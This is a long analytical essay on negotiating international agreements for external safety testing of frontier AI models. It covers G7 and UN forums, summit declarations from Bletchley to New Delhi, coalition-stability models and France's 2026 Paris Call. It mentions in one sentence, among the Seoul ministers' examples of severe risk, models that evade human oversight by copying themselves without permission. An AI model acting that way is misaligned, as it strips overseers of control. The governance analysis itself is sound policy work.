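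Still, the group might be useful to negotiators. Six of its ten members (the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore) also belong to the institutes' network. They already compare test methods there, and they have now promised each other to guard sensitive technology. Negotiators proposing joint testing among those six could at least point to that promise if someone objected that outsiders steal secrets. Such testing would leave out France, Germany, Italy and Canada, which belong to the G7 but did not sign.

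China's response was predictable. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

### Trading access for something else

At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, leaders discussed a different idea for a small group, a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use advanced American models, mainly to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. They were responding to the American order against foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had led Anthropic to disable both models for everyone, according to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper.

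The other leaders wanted access and needed something to offer in return. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of "complementary strengths" and described the EU as a growing market for AI in industry. Unnamed diplomatic sources were blunter, suggesting that partners should exchange innovations if Washington wanted to stop China from catching up.

Negotiators call this issue linkage. They combine two subjects so that each side's gain on one makes up for its loss on the other. Suppose the United States would lose 1 unit by granting access and Europe would gain 4. Suppose also that Europe would lose 2 units by tightening its controls against model theft and the United States would gain 3. Neither side would make its concession for nothing. If they make both together, each comes out 2 units ahead. The numbers are invented, but the method works whenever each side values what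 it receives more than what it gives.

A testing agreement could use the same method. The scheme Reuters described covered use of the models, which does not by itself show partners what the models can do with their safeguards removed. European governments could ask for their institutes to be among the trusted partners, with permission to run evaluations and share the results. In return, they might offer security controls, or test findings that help American companies repair their safeguards. Washington could present the deal as controlled access for allies and avoid calling it external review.

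Linkage would require the Europeans to make concessions to regain access to models that they could use as ordinary customers before the order. If the tactic succeeds, a government has reason to cut off access again when it wants another concession. Linkage also makes it easier for a dispute over one subject to spread to the other, which is presumably one reason for leaving chip controls out of the September talks with China. Linkage is safest when the same officials control both subjects and the agreement states what happens to testing if the other half of the bargain fails.

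The companies favoured a small group too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called at a closed lunch in Évian for a US-led coalition to shape AI rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum for testing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reported that no binding commitments followed. The leaders took up the access problem within a week of the order, much faster than a universal forum would have, but they left without a finished scheme.

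### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research on AI's risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and others. The first is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

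The consensus had ended by February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia supported the appointments, as did China and Russia. A US diplomat explained the American vote by calling the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence and saying that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

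The panel has much less power than that explanation implies. Its reports may inform policy but cannot prescribe it, and it has no right to examine anybody's model. The Dialogue ends in a summary by its co-chairs. The American objection makes more sense as a refusal to let the UN become the place where states settle such questions. If so, weakening the panel would not have won the US vote.

The vote also shows that a major party can fail to block a decision in a universal forum. The United States lost 117 to 2, and the panel went ahead. Its members serve in a personal capacity, so American researchers could join despite their government's opposition. But neither the panel nor the governments that voted for it gained any access to American models.

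China supports the UN but also uses other forums. After the September summit, its foreign ministry called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and, in the same answer, again asked for the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. A negotiator could therefore ask Beijing to support common definitions or reporting formats at the UN while it discusses specific incidents with Washington in private.

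The UN is best suited to testing work that needs wide acceptance and few secrets. States could agree on terms for levels of access, or on a standard form for incident reports, and governments without their own institutes would have a say. The UN is a poor place to decide who may see an unreleased model, because nearly 200 governments would want to know the conditions, and a government that fears theft would not disclose much to them.

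### How many states does an agreement need?

An agreement that seeks wide participation must also give each member a reason to stay. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No world government can force states to cut pollution, so an agreement lasts only if no member does better by leaving and no outsider does better by joining.

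In a simplified version, there are ten identical states. A state gives up 10 by joining, and each state that joins gives every state, including outsiders, a benefit of 3. Members act together and keep their commitments only while doing so leaves the group better off.

With three members, each would receive 3 × 3 = 9 and spend 10, for a net loss of 1, so they would give up. With four members, each would receive 4 × 3 = 12 and spend 10, for a net gain of 2. An outsider would receive the same 12 and spend nothing.

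The coalition of four is stable because no party gains by leaving or joining. If one member leaves, the other three no longer gain from cooperating and stop, so the departing member's payoff falls from 2 to 0. If an outsider joins, the coalition has five members and the newcomer gets 15 − 10 = 5, which is less than the 12 it got by staying out.

All ten states would do much better together. Each would receive 30, give up 10 and keep 20, for a total of 200. The stable coalition of four yields 2 for each member and 12 for each of the six outsiders, or 80 in all. The stable number remains four even if there are more states in the world. Barrett concluded more broadly that self-enforcing agreements tend to attract many members only when cooperation adds little to what states would have achieved separately.

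This is a useful warning against judging a testing agreement by its number of signatories. But the model fits AI testing poorly, mainly because it treats states as interchangeable, when most frontier AI models come from the United States and China. Four governments without frontier models could sign a perfect agreement and still have little to test beyond open-weight models and public interfaces.

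To allow for this, suppose that a state with frontier models gives every state a benefit of 9 by joining, and a state without them gives 0.5. Four states without models would each receive 2 at a cost of 10, so they would not join. The two states with models would each receive 18 and keep 8 after costs. If either left, the other would receive 9 at a cost of 10, so it would leave too. The stable coalition is now the two states with models, and the others benefit without joining.

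That looks like a strong case for talks between Washington and Beijing, but it assumes that opening models to review has a cost of 10. A government that fears losing its technological lead may put that cost at 30, in which case it would stay out even if the other joined. The obstacle is then mainly what membership would expose, rather than free-riding. Partial access or stronger security could lower the cost, but recruiting more small states would not.

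Two of the model's other assumptions are doubtful here. The first is that members stop cooperating when one leaves, but Britain would hardly close its institute because Japan had withdrawn from an agreement. The second is that outsiders receive the full benefit, as they do in the example, but members of a testing group can keep their results to themselves. Everyone gains if a company fixes a dangerous flaw, but only those with the report know how the evaluators found it.

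### Starting with the willing

If an agreement can keep some benefits for members, that supports a different strategy of starting with the most committed states and admitting others later. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that this sequence can produce deeper cooperation. Reluctant states lower the common standard when they help write the original rules, but if they join later, they have to decide whether to accept a standard that already exists.

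Suppose five states would allow foreign evaluators 20, 15, 10, 5 and 2 days with an unreleased model. If all five must approve the text at the outset, the least willing state can limit the agreement to about 2 days. If the two most willing states begin alone, they might agree on 15. The state that preferred 10 may then accept 15 days in exchange for seeing the group's results, and the state that preferred 5 might join once it has watched the system work without leaks. As long as the founders can veto a weaker standard, later members cannot easily lower it to 2 days.

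The European Union grew from a small core of countries, with new members accepting most of the existing rules when they joined. The British and American institutes could have served as a similar core for AI testing, since their joint evaluations gave other institutes a working example to study before they made commitments themselves.

However, admitting willing states first and reluctant ones later, as in the theory, causes a problem for AI testing. The most reluctant states may also hold most of the models, so the founders could wait years before their rules apply to any important model. In the meantime, they can test open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and build a record of keeping secrets. This gives a reluctant government better evidence about the risk of joining, though it may still not want to join.

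Countries that join later may also reject rules made without them. China has asked for AI standards to rest on broad consensus, and it would have reason to object if a Western group chose the tests and defined "dangerous" before inviting it to join. India or Brazil might object too, even if they agreed with most of the rules. A strict standard that many countries see as imposed by others could be less useful than a modest one with wider support.

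The founders can reduce this problem by deciding early which rules are open to change. Some rules, such as protection for a developer's secrets and a minimum period of access, need to stay fixed because weakening them would defeat the purpose of the agreement. The group could review others, such as the choice of languages, the list of risks and the format of reports, whenever a new member joins. It could also publish its draft methods and invite non-member states to comment, through the UN if they prefer. A government that helped shape the tests would find it harder to dismiss them later as foreign rules.

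## Writing the text: what is given up to keep a party in

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, ten governments and the EU recognised their increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models developed in their countries, according to *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement published by the UK Government. Six months later, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised only a role in "promoting credible external evaluations". The Seoul wording is weaker because a government can promote evaluations, for example by holding a conference, even if none take place.

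The two sentences come from different groups of governments, so one is not simply an edit of the other. Still, negotiators make this kind of change to keep a reluctant party in. Diluting a commitment can be worth it, but only if the negotiators know what they give up with each change.

### How drafters weaken a clause

Concessions are easiest to find in the verbs. "Will" commits a party to act, while "plan" describes an aim that may change. "Encourage" is a request for somebody else to act, and "note" does not necessarily imply approval. In the UK Government's copy of the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders "welcome" their own statement on safety science but only "note" the safety commitments companies had made.

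Qualifiers can weaken a promise without changing its verb. Under the Bletchley chair's statement, governments plan to share test results "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". Some exception for details that would help attackers is sensible, but the government holding the results decides what is appropriate and need not tell the others when it withholds something. Drafters can keep the exception and limit the damage by requiring parties to give notice whenever they use it.

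Drafters can also narrow a clause's scope. The Seoul ministers wanted external evaluations for models that "could pose severe risks", so somebody must judge a model's danger before the test that would reveal it. In the same paragraph, the ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, which leaves out systems that companies use only internally.

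National discretion lets each government set its own standard. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) allows countries to classify risks "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Two governments could test the same model, put it in different risk classes and both comply. The wording helps governments that cannot promise new legislation but makes their results harder to compare.

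Ambiguity allows parties to sign the same words while expecting different things. Neither the Bletchley chair's statement nor the Seoul ministers' text specifies what an "external" evaluator must be external to. Washington could satisfy the clause by having its own institute test American models, while a French official could hope it covers French evaluators too. Readers cannot tell whether the drafters left the word open on purpose. Ambiguity does little harm where the parties would act alike anyway, as with the "SI" and "AI" readouts of the US–China incident channel, but where they would act differently, it only postpones the argument until somebody asks for a test.

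Finally, drafters can leave out any way to detect a breach. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, governments intend to "report progress" but name no recipient, deadline or format. The Seoul ministers also hoped to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit. They assigned nobody to check, and the Paris statement does not mention thresholds.

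### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and three other political scientists, offers a way to compare texts that differ in several respects at once. It rates an agreement on three scales:

- Obligation is how firmly the parties are bound. An unconditional legal duty ranks at the top, and an express statement that the text is not legally binding ranks at the bottom.
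- Precision is how clearly the rules define the required conduct. At the bottom of the scale, nobody could determine whether a party had complied.
- Delegation is how much authority the parties give to a third party, such as a court or inspectorate, to interpret, apply or add to the rules.

The scales are independent, so a treaty can be binding and exact but have no inspectors. Weaker verbs mostly lower obligation, ambiguity lowers precision, and removing an outside monitor lowers delegation. None of the scales measures scope, so a strict ban on one kind of weapons test can score as high as a strict ban on all of them. This matters when a negotiator offers a firm text on a narrow subject.

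The table applies these scales roughly to the testing or safety passages in the main summit texts. The Paris entry is based on the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and the New Delhi entry on the text and list of endorsers published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

| Text | Participants | Passage on testing | Obligation, precision, delegation |
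|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries, including the US, UK and China, and the EU | Developers have a strong responsibility for safety, including through testing | Low, low, none |
| Bletchley chair's statement, 2023 | 10 countries, including the US and UK but not China, and the EU | Governments see that external evaluations take place, and plan to share results | Low, medium, none |
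| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, 2024 | The same 10 countries and the EU | Cooperation "may include" exchanging evaluations or creating them jointly | Low, low, none |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries, including the US and UK but not China, and the EU | Governments promote external evaluations of models that could pose severe risks | Low, medium, none |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 57 states, including China but not the US or UK, and various organisations | None; signatories "note" earlier voluntary commitments | Low, low, none |
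| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 90 states, including the US, UK and China, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None; endorsers recognise a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks | Lowest, low, none |

The count of 57 for Paris leaves out a second entry for Estonia. The usual press figure of 61 apparently includes international bodies.

None of these texts is a treaty, and none gives an outside body authority over a test, so they differ mainly in precision. The Bletchley chair's statement was the most exact about procedure. It covered frontier models developed in each country, called for tests before and after deployment, and specified that results would go to the countries where a model would be deployed. The Seoul ministers used a weaker verb but described the danger more exactly. Their examples of severe risk included models that help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological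 weapons and models that evade human oversight, for instance by copying themselves without permission.

By the New Delhi summit, testing had almost disappeared from the text. The declaration does not contain the words "testing", "evaluation" or "safety", and refers instead to "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and "industry-led voluntary measures". A separate commitment on evaluation was announced at the summit. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, its participants would develop datasets and benchmarks for under-represented languages, with "flexibility" over methods. The aim was to make AI work better for more people rather than to find dangerous capabilities.

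### Did the wording decide who signed?

The United States approved the Bletchley and Seoul texts under President Biden, then refused the Paris text three weeks after President Trump took office. The change of government is the simplest explanation for that refusal, though it does not explain why the Trump administration signed in New Delhi a year later.

The wording of the Paris and New Delhi texts may explain how the Americans responded to each. They reportedly objected to the Paris text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The Paris signatories called for AI that was "sustainable for people and the planet", listed gender equality among the questions for global reflection, and reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's planned AI panel and dialogue. None of that is in the New Delhi declaration,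 which includes a promise to respect national sovereignty and repeatedly describes its programmes as voluntary.

The UN passage is a particularly good candidate for a concession made to keep the United States in. In February 2026, the same month it signed in New Delhi, the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN panel, so it would have had trouble endorsing a declaration that supported the panel.

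However, the Americans also had more to gain in New Delhi than in Paris, where Vance had gone largely to criticise European regulation. According to Brookings, they used the New Delhi summit to promote a programme for exporting American chips, cloud services and models, with new finance and a technology branch of the Peace Corps to help install them. Rejecting the host's declaration would have made the programme harder to sell.

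The EU's member states had approved the Paris text by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). A copy circulated the next day, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is almost identical to the final version. The main change was that signatories took note of other forums' efforts instead of claiming to have "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance. The hosts evidently kept the passages that the Americans reportedly disliked, but the drafts don't show whether Washington had asked for their removal.

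The New Delhi text was also ready early. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, already contains the voluntary clauses. The draft is labelled "revised", so an earlier version existed, but without that version nobody can tell whether India added the clauses to win American support.

Wording explains the British decisions less well. On the day Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, Downing Street complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about security, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). A minister, Baroness Twycross, gave the same reasons in a letter to a fellow peer (2025). Yet Britain then signed the New Delhi declaration, which is less specific about governance and does not mention national security.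 Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with in Paris, according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

A comment in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* attributed Britain's refusal to sign the summit declaration partly to strategic alignment with Washington. Alex Norris, a British minister, denied this in an interview quoted in LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was 'based on what's best'*. Britain made the same choice as the United States on both occasions, refusing once and signing once, but two cases are weak evidence of strategic alignment.

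The G7 is a better test of wording, because a known American objection shaped a text that the United States then approved. The digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026 after months of negotiation. AI's environmental impact was a main point of dispute with the United States, and the final text addressed it only as energy consumption, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact*. The ministers acknowledged that AI would put "increasing pressure on electricity grids".

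"Only" may be slightly too strong. CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety* also finds a reference to natural resources. Japan's Digital Agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2026) lists the "Resilience and Resource Efficiency" of the digital sector as one of the meeting's four priority areas. Either way, the ministers turned an environmental problem into one of supply and efficiency. The New Delhi declaration treats energy in much the same way, and Washington approved both.

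Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister who chaired the meeting, said she had wanted the United States to recognise that the issue needed discussion, which it had not done when the talks began. She conceded that "very precise, robust actions" from Washington would have been too much to expect. The recognition was a small gain for months of work, although France may use the sentence to reopen the subject.

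The passage on AI safety seems to have caused less trouble. The ministers recognised that malicious actors could misuse AI and promised an "innovation-friendly approach" to the risks. The Japanese version of the G7 declaration gives cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological capabilities as examples. It also mentions making risk-assessment frameworks easier to compare and names the institutes' network. The United States thus approved more on assessing risk in May 2026 than it had in New Delhi in February. A host that mainly wanted testing could have dropped the environmental language early and asked for a firmer sentence on shared assessments in return.

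The wording, especially on the UN and the environment, therefore probably mattered to Washington, and less so to London. But neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration had a testing clause, so the fact that the United States refused the first and endorsed the second is weak evidence of whether it would sign a text that had one.

### Leaving out the part that needs inspection

Negotiators in the Cold War faced a more direct refusal of outside inspection. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks in 1958 on ending all nuclear tests. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory, for example by collecting radioactive debris with aircraft. Small underground explosions were harder to identify because they could look like earthquakes on the seismographs of the time. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of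 some suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union considered such visits a cover for spying.

By early 1963 the Americans had reduced their request to about seven inspections a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three. This gap was harder to close than it looks, because the two sides had also not agreed on how inspectors would work, including how large an area they could search, and some American senators already thought seven was too few.

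The Americans and British had already proposed two draft treaties in August 1962, one banning all tests with inspections and another banning tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, without inspections. Moscow rejected the partial ban at first but accepted the idea in July 1963, and the three governments then completed the text in less than two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty did not ban underground tests unless their debris crossed a border.

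The treaty ranks high on Abbott and his colleagues' scales of obligation and precision, and very low on their scale of delegation. Its wording is firm, with no "as appropriate" to soften the duties. The drafters conceded almost entirely on scope, limiting the treaty to what each government could check for itself.

The treaty ended atmospheric testing by its three original signatories, and radioactive fallout declined sharply. More than a hundred states eventually joined. Compliance was good, although gas and dust sometimes escaped from underground tests and the superpowers accused each other of letting them cross borders.

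The compromise let the arms race continue through underground testing. Both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. President Kennedy had promised his military chiefs an active programme of underground testing, which helped secure the Senate's approval by 80 votes to 19. France and China stayed out and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Fear of fallout had driven much of the public campaign against testing, so by reducing fallout the treaty weakened the pressure for a complete ban.

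Negotiators on AI could draw a similar line between released and unreleased models. Foreign institutes can already test anything on public sale, so an agreement about released models would need little new access. It could include firm requirements for parties to use common methods and publish their results. However, the 1963 treaty stopped the explosions that did most to spread fallout, while an AI agreement limited to released models would leave out the most capable systems, including dangerous ones that an evaluator might have caught before release. Narrowing the scope is a good concession only if the agreement still covers a large share of the danger.

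### Can parties tighten a weak text later?

In a 1980 book on fisheries management, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal stated his "law of the least ambitious program". If an agreement needs the consent of every significant party, and each party judges it only on its merits, the agreement will go no further than the least enthusiastic party accepts. The second condition matters because a party may accept more if it gets something in return, as in issue linkage.

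The two texts from the Bletchley summit fit the law well. The declaration that China approved placed responsibility for testing on developers, while the statement without China gave governments a role in external evaluations. China's absence may not explain the difference, since the smaller group also consisted mostly of close partners. A smaller group does not always agree on more, either. In Seoul, 27 countries agreed on a passage about external evaluations that the leaders of ten countries had left out of their own declaration a day earlier.

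At the later summits, participation grew to 90 states and the testing passages disappeared, but negotiators may not have traded one for the other. France wanted a summit about investment and adoption, and India wanted one about development, so their drafts may never have contained a testing clause.

India wanted many signatures. On the day the declaration was due, the country's IT minister said that he had more than 70 signatories and hoped to pass 80, but the text had still not appeared a day later, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The wording had been ready for at least ten days, so the delay gained endorsements but did not strengthen the text. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported criticism that the result was too generic to protect the public. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist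 who campaigns for AI safety, told reporters that the most important thing was "that there are any commitments at all" (Dawn, 2026).

Russell's view is easier to defend if governments return to a weak text and improve it, as they did with the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 asked states to cooperate on research and take "appropriate measures", but set no limits on the chemicals that deplete ozone. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Its parties agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996.

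The Montreal Protocol was designed to be tightened over time. It required a scientific and technical review at least every four years. If the parties could not reach consensus on a deeper cut, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of their total consumption of the controlled chemicals could impose it on all of them. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that had not joined, and industry found substitutes for CFCs faster than many had expected. AI has no comparable substitute that would make testing unnecessary, but negotiators can copy the protocol's regular reviews.

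The nuclear case turned out differently. In the preamble to the 1963 treaty, the three governments declared that they would keep negotiating to end all tests, but they set no date and created no body to pursue the goal. States did not adopt a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

Weak wording in AI agreements seems to do less lasting harm when someone is responsible for following it up. In Seoul, leaders expressed only a "shared ambition" to develop a network of institutes, yet the network began work within six months and has since produced common guidance. It had staff, budgets and a technical job to do. The thresholds for severe risk had a target date but no organisation responsible for them, and the next summit's statement left them out.

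### Which clauses to trade

Before weakening a clause to keep a party in, a negotiator can ask what the party could do under the weaker clause that it could not do under the stronger one. If the answer is nothing, little is lost by conceding it. This is usually true of titles, preambles and the official name for the technology. If the party could avoid a particular test or report, the negotiator should ask whether the other parties would notice and whether they could restore the clause later. The negotiator should keep the clauses that let them do both.

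Suppose a small group is considering this draft: "Each party's institute will send the other institutes a summary of its tests of frontier models within 30 days. It may withhold details that would help an attacker, but will tell the others that it has done so. The parties will review this arrangement after one year." A resisting party asks for five changes.

| Request | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
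| Remove "safety" from the title | Accept | The institutes would send the same summaries |
| Replace "will" with "intends to" | Accept | The text is not legally binding anyway, and the others can still see whether a summary arrives |
| Cover only cyber and biological risks | Accept for the first year | The parties can widen the scope at the review |
| Add "as appropriate" after "send" | Refuse | The exception already protects sensitive details, and a party could now send nothing |
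| Drop the notice of withheld details | Refuse | The others could not tell a clean result from a censored one |

It is usually better to narrow the agreement's scope than to add a qualifier to every sentence. A narrow but firm clause makes clear what it leaves out, and the institutes gain experience with what it covers. If the clause is broad but qualified, each party can claim to comply while doing very little, and the others cannot point to a clear failure when they ask for stronger wording.

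The review needs similar protection. In a non-binding text, one party can still block a stronger version, so the negotiator should at least secure a fixed date, a named official to prepare the meeting and a written account of how many summaries each institute sent. If the resisting party will sign only without the notice and the review, the others would have to give up the two clauses they could use to expose or repair the remaining concessions. They should compare that version with the one they could approve without that party.

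## What to do when one party will not sign

In October 2026 France, which chaired the G7, had a proposal for joint testing that one of the seven members would not approve. Within three weeks France had published a summary on its own authority and gathered signatures from AI companies and a different set of governments. Any host has similar options when a party refuses to approve its text. The best option depends largely on whether the work itself requires that party's participation or only the announcement does.

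### How the G7 talks failed

The United States was still approving G7 texts in the first half of the year. *Le G7 a produit des résultats, tout en montrant ses limites* (2026), an assessment by the French sustainable development institute IDDRI, counts nine consensus documents from the Évian summit in June, plus ministerial texts on the environment, trade, finance and other subjects. Japan Today reported that the digital ministers agreed in May to discuss AI safety and risk assessment, and that the leaders promised in June to coordinate more closely on frontier models.

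France then proposed a high-level group that would test the most advanced models and whose members would share information about risks and incidents. The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held two ministerial meetings, in September and October, to seek commitments to the group. On 4 November she told the French Senate that the effort had failed. *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Κουνέλη, 2026), a Greek account of Politico Europe's report, reports her explanation that the United States was not willing at that stage to issue a joint statement with the other six and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. She regretted this but said that France was going ahead with other Europeans.

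An anonymous White House official told Politico that France's proposed body lacked clearly defined responsibilities and would create unnecessary bureaucracy. According to UA.News, the official pointed instead to President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, saying it brings government and industry together to speed up innovation and deploy models safely. The Force is an American body for American companies, so it does not serve France's purpose of exchanging information between governments.

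The complaint about vagueness is more useful to France because it is easy to answer. Before the talks resume, French officials could write a one-page mandate listing the group's tasks, the institutes that would supply staff, and the date the group will close unless all members renew it. If Washington still calls the proposal vague, France will know that vagueness was not the main problem.

The technology ministers met by video on 20 October, and France published a presidency summary afterwards. According to Κουνέλη, France wrote that the ministers had considered creating a high-level group and coordinating more closely on identifying risks and sharing incident data. "Considered" is a careful choice because it is true even of a minister who rejected the group. A chair that writes "agreed" over a member's objection risks a public denial, and the other members will distrust its next summary.

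Le Hénanff has proposed returning to the subject in December, which is France's last chance to raise it as G7 chair before the United States takes over in 2027 and sets the agenda. The G20 presidency passes from the United States to the United Kingdom in 2027, after the leaders meet in Miami in December. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to put AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions that year, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A friendly chair will help, but the G20 also works by consensus and includes both the United States and China, so a proposal that failed among seven governments will not necessarily do better there.

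### The options after a refusal

France could have waited, as Washington asked. American companies make most of the models that the group would have tested, so an agreement with the United States is worth much more than one without it. A short delay also does little harm. But Le Hénanff did not mention an end date for the American assessment, so the delay could be long.

The decision to wait depends more on how much publishing without the party would reduce its chance of joining later than on that chance itself. Suppose France valued a text signed by all seven members at 10 and one signed by six at 4, or at 3 if the six published it three months later. If waiting gave a 40% chance of American agreement and publishing first halved it to 20%, waiting would be worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8 and publishing 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, so France should wait. If the chances were 20% and 10%, waiting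 would be worth 4.4 and publishing 4.6, so France should publish. If publishing did not reduce the chance of American agreement, France would gain nothing by waiting, however high that chance was. These figures are invented, but publishing may have little effect on whether the Americans join. France published the Paris summit statement without the United States in February 2025, and a year later the same administration endorsed the declaration in New Delhi.

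A presidency summary is the mildest way to publish. France did not single out the United States by name, and it put the idea of a high-level group on record so officials could take it up again. But the six members who might have accepted a commitment in October did not have to make one, and France lost a chance to learn how many would.

By proposing a text for six G7 members, without the United States, France would have found out whether the others were willing to sign. Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, France and the EU all have institutes in the international network, so they could have begun by testing released models and sharing the results. The difficulty is partly diplomatic, because a statement by six of the seven members draws attention to the missing one, and IDDRI judged in July that the G7 had kept its unity but that its future was far from assured. It is also unclear whether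 Germany and Italy would have signed without Washington, since Le Hénanff described only one member's refusal.

The G7 and G20 have also dealt with refusals by recording a dissent in a text that everyone approves. In May 2017, when Italy chaired the G7, the first Trump administration was reviewing its policy on the Paris climate agreement and asked for time. The leaders wrote in their communiqué that the United States was conducting a review and could not join the consensus on climate, and that the other six reaffirmed their commitment. Five days later Trump announced that the United States would leave the agreement, so the six would have gained nothing by waiting for the review.

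The G20 did the same at Hamburg that July. The leaders took note of the American withdrawal, and the other members declared the climate agreement irreversible. In return, the United States got a sentence about helping other countries to use fossil fuels more cleanly. This method lets readers see exactly who is committed to what, and it keeps the dissenting government in the document. But that government has to agree to the arrangement, and it does so mainly because it wants the rest of the text. The Hamburg declaration also covered trade, finance, health and migration. France's autumn text covered only one subject, so if the United States had dissented, it would have had nothing left to approve.

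France could therefore try a recorded dissent in December only if it put the testing group into a broader declaration. Supporters of testing would find this method even harder to use at the G20 in Miami. The United States drafts the text as host, so they would have to ask it to include a paragraph in which other members commit to something it opposes.

The remaining option is to take the agreement to another group. The host can invite governments that want the agreement and participants that the old forum would not have admitted, such as companies. But the host gives up the old group's standing and habits of cooperation, and the new participants may have signed an announcement without having the staff to carry it out. France chose this option on 9 November, five days after Le Hénanff's testimony.

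### The Paris Call

Before France went outside the G7, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway had issued an appeal on 21 September, also without the United States or China. It is apparently the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that the Paris signatories list among the earlier efforts they build on. Finland and Norway then signed the French text, so the two initiatives did not end up competing for supporters.

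President Macron brought together about 50 participants in Paris and by video. They included the leaders of eight other countries, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, representatives of the UN and the OECD, and executives from seven companies, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), which draws on a statement from the French presidency. The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which remains open to new signatories.

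Press reports give different counts of the governments and companies that signed, mainly because the official lists differ. The first list below comes from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the second from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
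|---|---|---|
| Governments | 6: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | 9: the same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | 10: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | 9: the same companies without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | 4: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

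Nine is the better figure for the number of governments that signed. Canada published its list on the day of the meeting with a note that it was still being updated, while the Dutch ministry published the next morning and dated all nine signatures to 9 November. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, used the earlier list and so counted Canada and five other countries. The seven companies mentioned in some reports are those that took part in the meeting, not those that signed. The Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Tokyo developer, which may have withdrawn. But it also omits all the civil society groups, so the ministry may have worked from a different list.

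These dates also suggest that Britain and Japan probably did not hold back at first. Their formal approval may have reached the organisers after Canada had compiled its list. Libnanews' account of the leaders' remarks contains no reservation about signing. Burnham offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchanges on risk assessment and mentioned her own country's institute, but added that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Her position concerns how to carry out the agreement and is compatible with signing it.

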